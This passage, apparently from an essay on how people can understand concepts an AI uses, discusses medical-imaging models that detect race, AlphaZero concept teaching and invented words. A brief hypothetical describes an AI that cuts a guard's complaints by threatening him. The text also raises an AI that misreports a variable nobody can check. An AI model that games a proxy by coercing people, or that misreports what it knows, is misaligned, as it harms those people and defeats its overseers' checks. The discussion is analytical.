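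The researchers then looked for a familiar explanation. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the X-rays, where bone shows most clearly, hardly affected the result. One ninth of an image usually worked almost as well as the whole. The models also performed well on images so heavily filtered that no anatomy was visible.

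Later studies point to several possible sources. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that the way a hospital takes the image matters. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, reached a similar conclusion with a system that compares two sets of X-rays and describes the differences in words. But on sets with known differences, the system's first answer was right only 47% of the time, or 23% on the hard ones, so its explanation is more useful for deciding what to investigate than as evidence of what the models use. Gichoya's group had also found that race prediction still worked on images from a single machine or a single hospital. In heart scans, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that most of the signal came from outside the heart, including from the fat under the skin and flaws in the image.

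Experts can go wrong when they explain such a signal in terms they already know. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) reports that one model was less likely to predict that a patient was Black if the collarbones sat higher relative to the top of the lungs. A panel suggested that this came from portable X-ray machines, which hospitals use for patients in bed. But the known association with portable machines would have pushed the prediction the other way, as would bone density and the curve of the spine, which the panel also suggested.

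The radiologist and the model look at the same image, so in terms of entropy the information is available to both, but the radiologist can't use it. A decomposition meant to describe what people perceive should therefore measure usable information, with the person in place of the probe. The case is also unusual because the hospitals had already recorded patients' self-reported race, which gave researchers the labels they needed to discover that the models detect it. The same experiment would not work for a feature that nobody had recorded.

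The models may also use the variable without being told to. According to an announcement on Everyday AI, MIT researchers found in 2024 that the models best at predicting demographic traits also showed the largest "fairness gaps", or differences in how well a model diagnoses different groups.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could read many human chess concepts from its activations. This is some evidence against the view that models share human concepts only because they learn from human data, though people did invent the rules of chess. The overlap has limits. In another network that plays at grandmaster level, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues could read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65%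 in deeper ones (*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, 2025).

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts that people lacked. They represented a concept as a direction *v* in the network's activations. To find candidates, they took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and compared it with inferior lines from the same search. They then looked for the simplest *v* for which

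*v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations along the preferred and inferior lines. Such a direction might represent a reason for choosing the plan.

To decide which candidate concepts were worth teaching, Schut and colleagues trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept, and tested whether it then chose the stronger version's moves in new positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because these could be described as well in terms of human games as in terms of AlphaZero's own.

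Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied three or four concepts each. They first solved puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
|---|---|---|
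| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness later justified giving up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a trade that would otherwise have lost the game.

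Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. With only four players, differences in puzzle difficulty could have affected the result. The players may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers checked for a general effect like this in the weaker AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions than from ones that illustrated a concept. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters. An answer also counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, which a player could find for a different reason. I would be surprised if none of the improvement came from learning the concepts, but the study doesn't show how much did.

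### Instruments, teaching and new words

A new instrument helps when the person's data lack any trace of the fact. If the owner installs a display for the scale, they see the reading Z as well as X₁, and their uncertainty about the scale falls from H(Y|X₁) to H(Y|X₁,Z), which is zero if the display works. The display must read the scale directly, not through the AI, or the owner gains only another report from the AI. Somebody also has to know what to measure, because an instrument can't easily reveal a variable that nobody has thought of.

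Teaching adds nothing to the person's data. The grandmasters had the whole board in front of them before and after the lessons, but afterwards they found AlphaZero's move more often in positions they had not seen before. Teaching therefore raises usable information while the entropies stay the same. It works best for concepts just beyond what the learner already knows, and the chess study favored such cases in two ways. It used world champions as pupils, and it discarded concepts that a weaker network couldn't learn. We can therefore infer little from its success rate about a typical machine concept.

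*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing words. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers. Hewitt and colleagues add a new word and adjust its numbers, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, until prompts that contain the word produce the intended kind of response. They made words for human notions of length and diversity, and one for the model's notion of a good response. People can combine such a word with ordinary language, as in "write a reply that is *good* in the model's sense, but shorter", and learn what it means from the results.

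Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a new word lets people refer to a variable but doesn't necessarily let them recognise it. The owner could ask the AI for scenes high in "zib" and still be unable to tell whether tonight's scene is one of them. The variable becomes an anchor only if the examples teach the owner to judge it independently. The demonstrations with length and diversity don't test this, because people already had those concepts.

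One objection is that ordinary language can describe any concept if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues reply that long descriptions are awkward to combine, whereas a short word such as "house" easily forms "houseboat". Another objection is that better models will come to share our concepts anyway. Hewitt and colleagues expect superhuman systems to diverge from our concepts instead, since these systems can by definition do things that people can't yet do. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on the same question, suggests that concepts of everyday objects may stay shared while theoretical ones diverge, because physics has changed a great deal since ancient Greece but the concept of a dog has not.

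All three remedies fail when no instrument could detect any effect of a variable and no person can work it out. Such a variable might combine ten thousand faint cues, none of which means anything alone. People could name it and see its value on a screen, but they would need the AI to get that value. They could still test the AI's predictions about things they can observe, which would show whether the variable is useful, but not whether the AI reports it truthfully when nobody can check.

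### What people know from having bodies

People also have concepts that an AI may lack. Psychologists ask people to rate how strongly they experience what a word refers to through each sense or through action, such as how much "lemon" involves taste or "kick" involves the legs. Researchers can ask a language model the same questions and compare its ratings with theirs. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites work by Xu and colleagues suggesting that language models struggle with these judgements for single words. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome the study as a way to separate what people learn through language from what they learn through their senses.

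A model can close some of the gap without having a body. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* also cites a study by Wu and colleagues, in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's other ratings. For some senses, text alone can bring a model close to human judgements, as GPT-4's results for colour showed. Training on images should help most with how things look. But a photograph of a suitcase doesn't record how heavy it feels, and a video of someone lifting it shows only the outward signs of effort.

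A model that predicts people's ratings of heaviness well may have learned only which words people call heavy. The rating is then a good anchor, because the person can give it and the model's state determines it, but the felt weight of a particular suitcase may still be available only to the person carrying it. *Language writ large* argues that language models have no capacity to connect words to their referents through the senses. Better rating predictions wouldn't refute that argument, because it is about meaning. For translation, a more useful test is whether the model can distinguish two situations that feel different to a person but that people would describe in the same words.

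### Things that no ordinary sensor settles

Ordinary sensors don't settle whether the diamond is genuine, but a jeweller has instruments that can. Another person's experience is harder to determine.

Suppose the guard is in pain one day in ten and hides it on half of those days, but never complains without cause. The owner and the AI both notice every complaint, so "the guard complained" is a perfect anchor. Whether the guard is in pain has 0.47 bits of entropy, and 0.28 bits remain even after the owner and the AI pool everything they have seen. The guard knows the answer but is not one of the two observers, and adding more observers like them wouldn't help.

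Complaints are a poor substitute for pain because the two concepts relate differently to other things. A painkiller reduces the guard's pain and therefore the complaints, whereas a threat reduces only the complaints, yet an AI with the goal of preventing complaints could use either. A researcher could use such relations to find a variable in the AI that behaves as pain should, and treat its value as a probability rather than a direct measurement. This is the best method available, but it depends on the person's theory of pain being right, and the owner could not detect by observation an error that leaves the guard's behaviour unchanged.

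Brain scans might narrow the uncertainty. But researchers decide which brain activity indicates pain by comparing scans with what people report, so the method is least reliable for beings that can't report anything. Philosophers also disagree about whether all the physical facts would settle what another being feels.

Some questions would remain even if they did. Two people may agree on exactly how much pain the guard is in and disagree about whether the job justifies it. Anchors can help an AI identify the situation they are arguing about and predict each person's verdict, but they can't determine which verdict the AI should act on.

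### Observers with no sense in common

If the owner saw only visible light and the AI saw only the infrared radiation that warm objects give off, they would still share a good deal of information when watching the same room at the same time. A person walking through would appear in both views, so the person's position could be an anchor, and paired records would reveal it.

Suppose there are no paired records. The owner has seen many boxes, half of them red and half blue. The AI has seen many boxes in another building, half of them warm and half cold. These records are consistent with every red box being warm, with every blue box being warm, and with colour and warmth being unrelated. More records of the same kind wouldn't show which is true, and matching by relations fails because the two halves are symmetric.

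What could decide is a model of the world that produced both views. Let *w* be the physical state of a box, including its paint and its contents. If the two sensors' errors are unrelated, *w* mediates between the views, and

P(x₁|x₂) = Σ P(x₁|*w*) P(*w*|x₂)

where the sum covers all possible states. One reasons from the AI's reading back to the physical state, and then forward to what the owner would see. If the manufacturer paints all heated boxes red, a warm reading translates as "red".

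The model must include the sensors as well as the objects. Ordinary window glass lets visible light through but blocks most of the infrared radiation from a warm body. If a thief stands behind a window, the owner sees the thief and the AI sees a blank surface. Someone who translates the AI's view without accounting for the glass would conclude that nobody is there, when in fact the AI can't tell.

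People rarely need such a model to understand each other, because they have similar senses and can point to the same object, which supplies the paired records. With an AI, somebody has to build the model, and any mistakes in it carry over into the translation. If the AI supplies the model, the owner must first understand that model, which raises the same translation problem.

### Noticing that an anchor is missing

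People may be able to detect a variable that only the AI has from how well the AI predicts outcomes. If it predicts an outcome better than anyone could from all the variables already translated, its state must contain something else that is relevant. For example, the X-ray models had an AUC above 0.95, compared with 0.65 for the named factors combined. This test needs an outcome that people can check, so it would miss a variable that affects nothing they record.

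The chess study measured something similar inside the network. Schut and colleagues collected activations from human games and from AlphaZero's games, and found the main directions in which each set varied. They tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the human directions, and separately from AlphaZero's. The *novelty score* is the squared error with the human directions minus the squared error with AlphaZero's. If a concept of length 1 has a squared error of 0.6 with the human directions and 0.1 with AlphaZero's, its score is 0.5. They kept a concept only if its score was positive no matter how many directions they used. A high score doesn't prove that people lack the concept, since they may understand a plan and choose not to play it.

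When only the person has a variable, one can change it while holding everything shared constant. If someone replaces the diamond with a glass copy of the same weight and appearance, and the AI's state stays the same, that state contains no information about whether the diamond is genuine. A failed probe is weaker evidence that the information is missing, because a better probe might find it.

Naming a machine concept after the closest human one can hide the fact that the two lack a shared anchor. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of the "sentiment neuron", a single activation that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. The familiar name makes it easy to assume that the neuron represents what people mean by sentiment. A new name would remind them that it probably differs in ways they haven't yet found.

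Suppose the AI in the vault has learned to recognise a faint hum that occurs before the lock fails. The owner has no concept for this hum. During the weeks on record, it occurred mostly on damp nights, so the owner's closest concept is humidity. When the hum returns on a dry night, the translator reports that the air is damp, and the owner switches on a dehumidifier. If it had reported that an unnamed variable was unusually high, the owner might have checked the lock.
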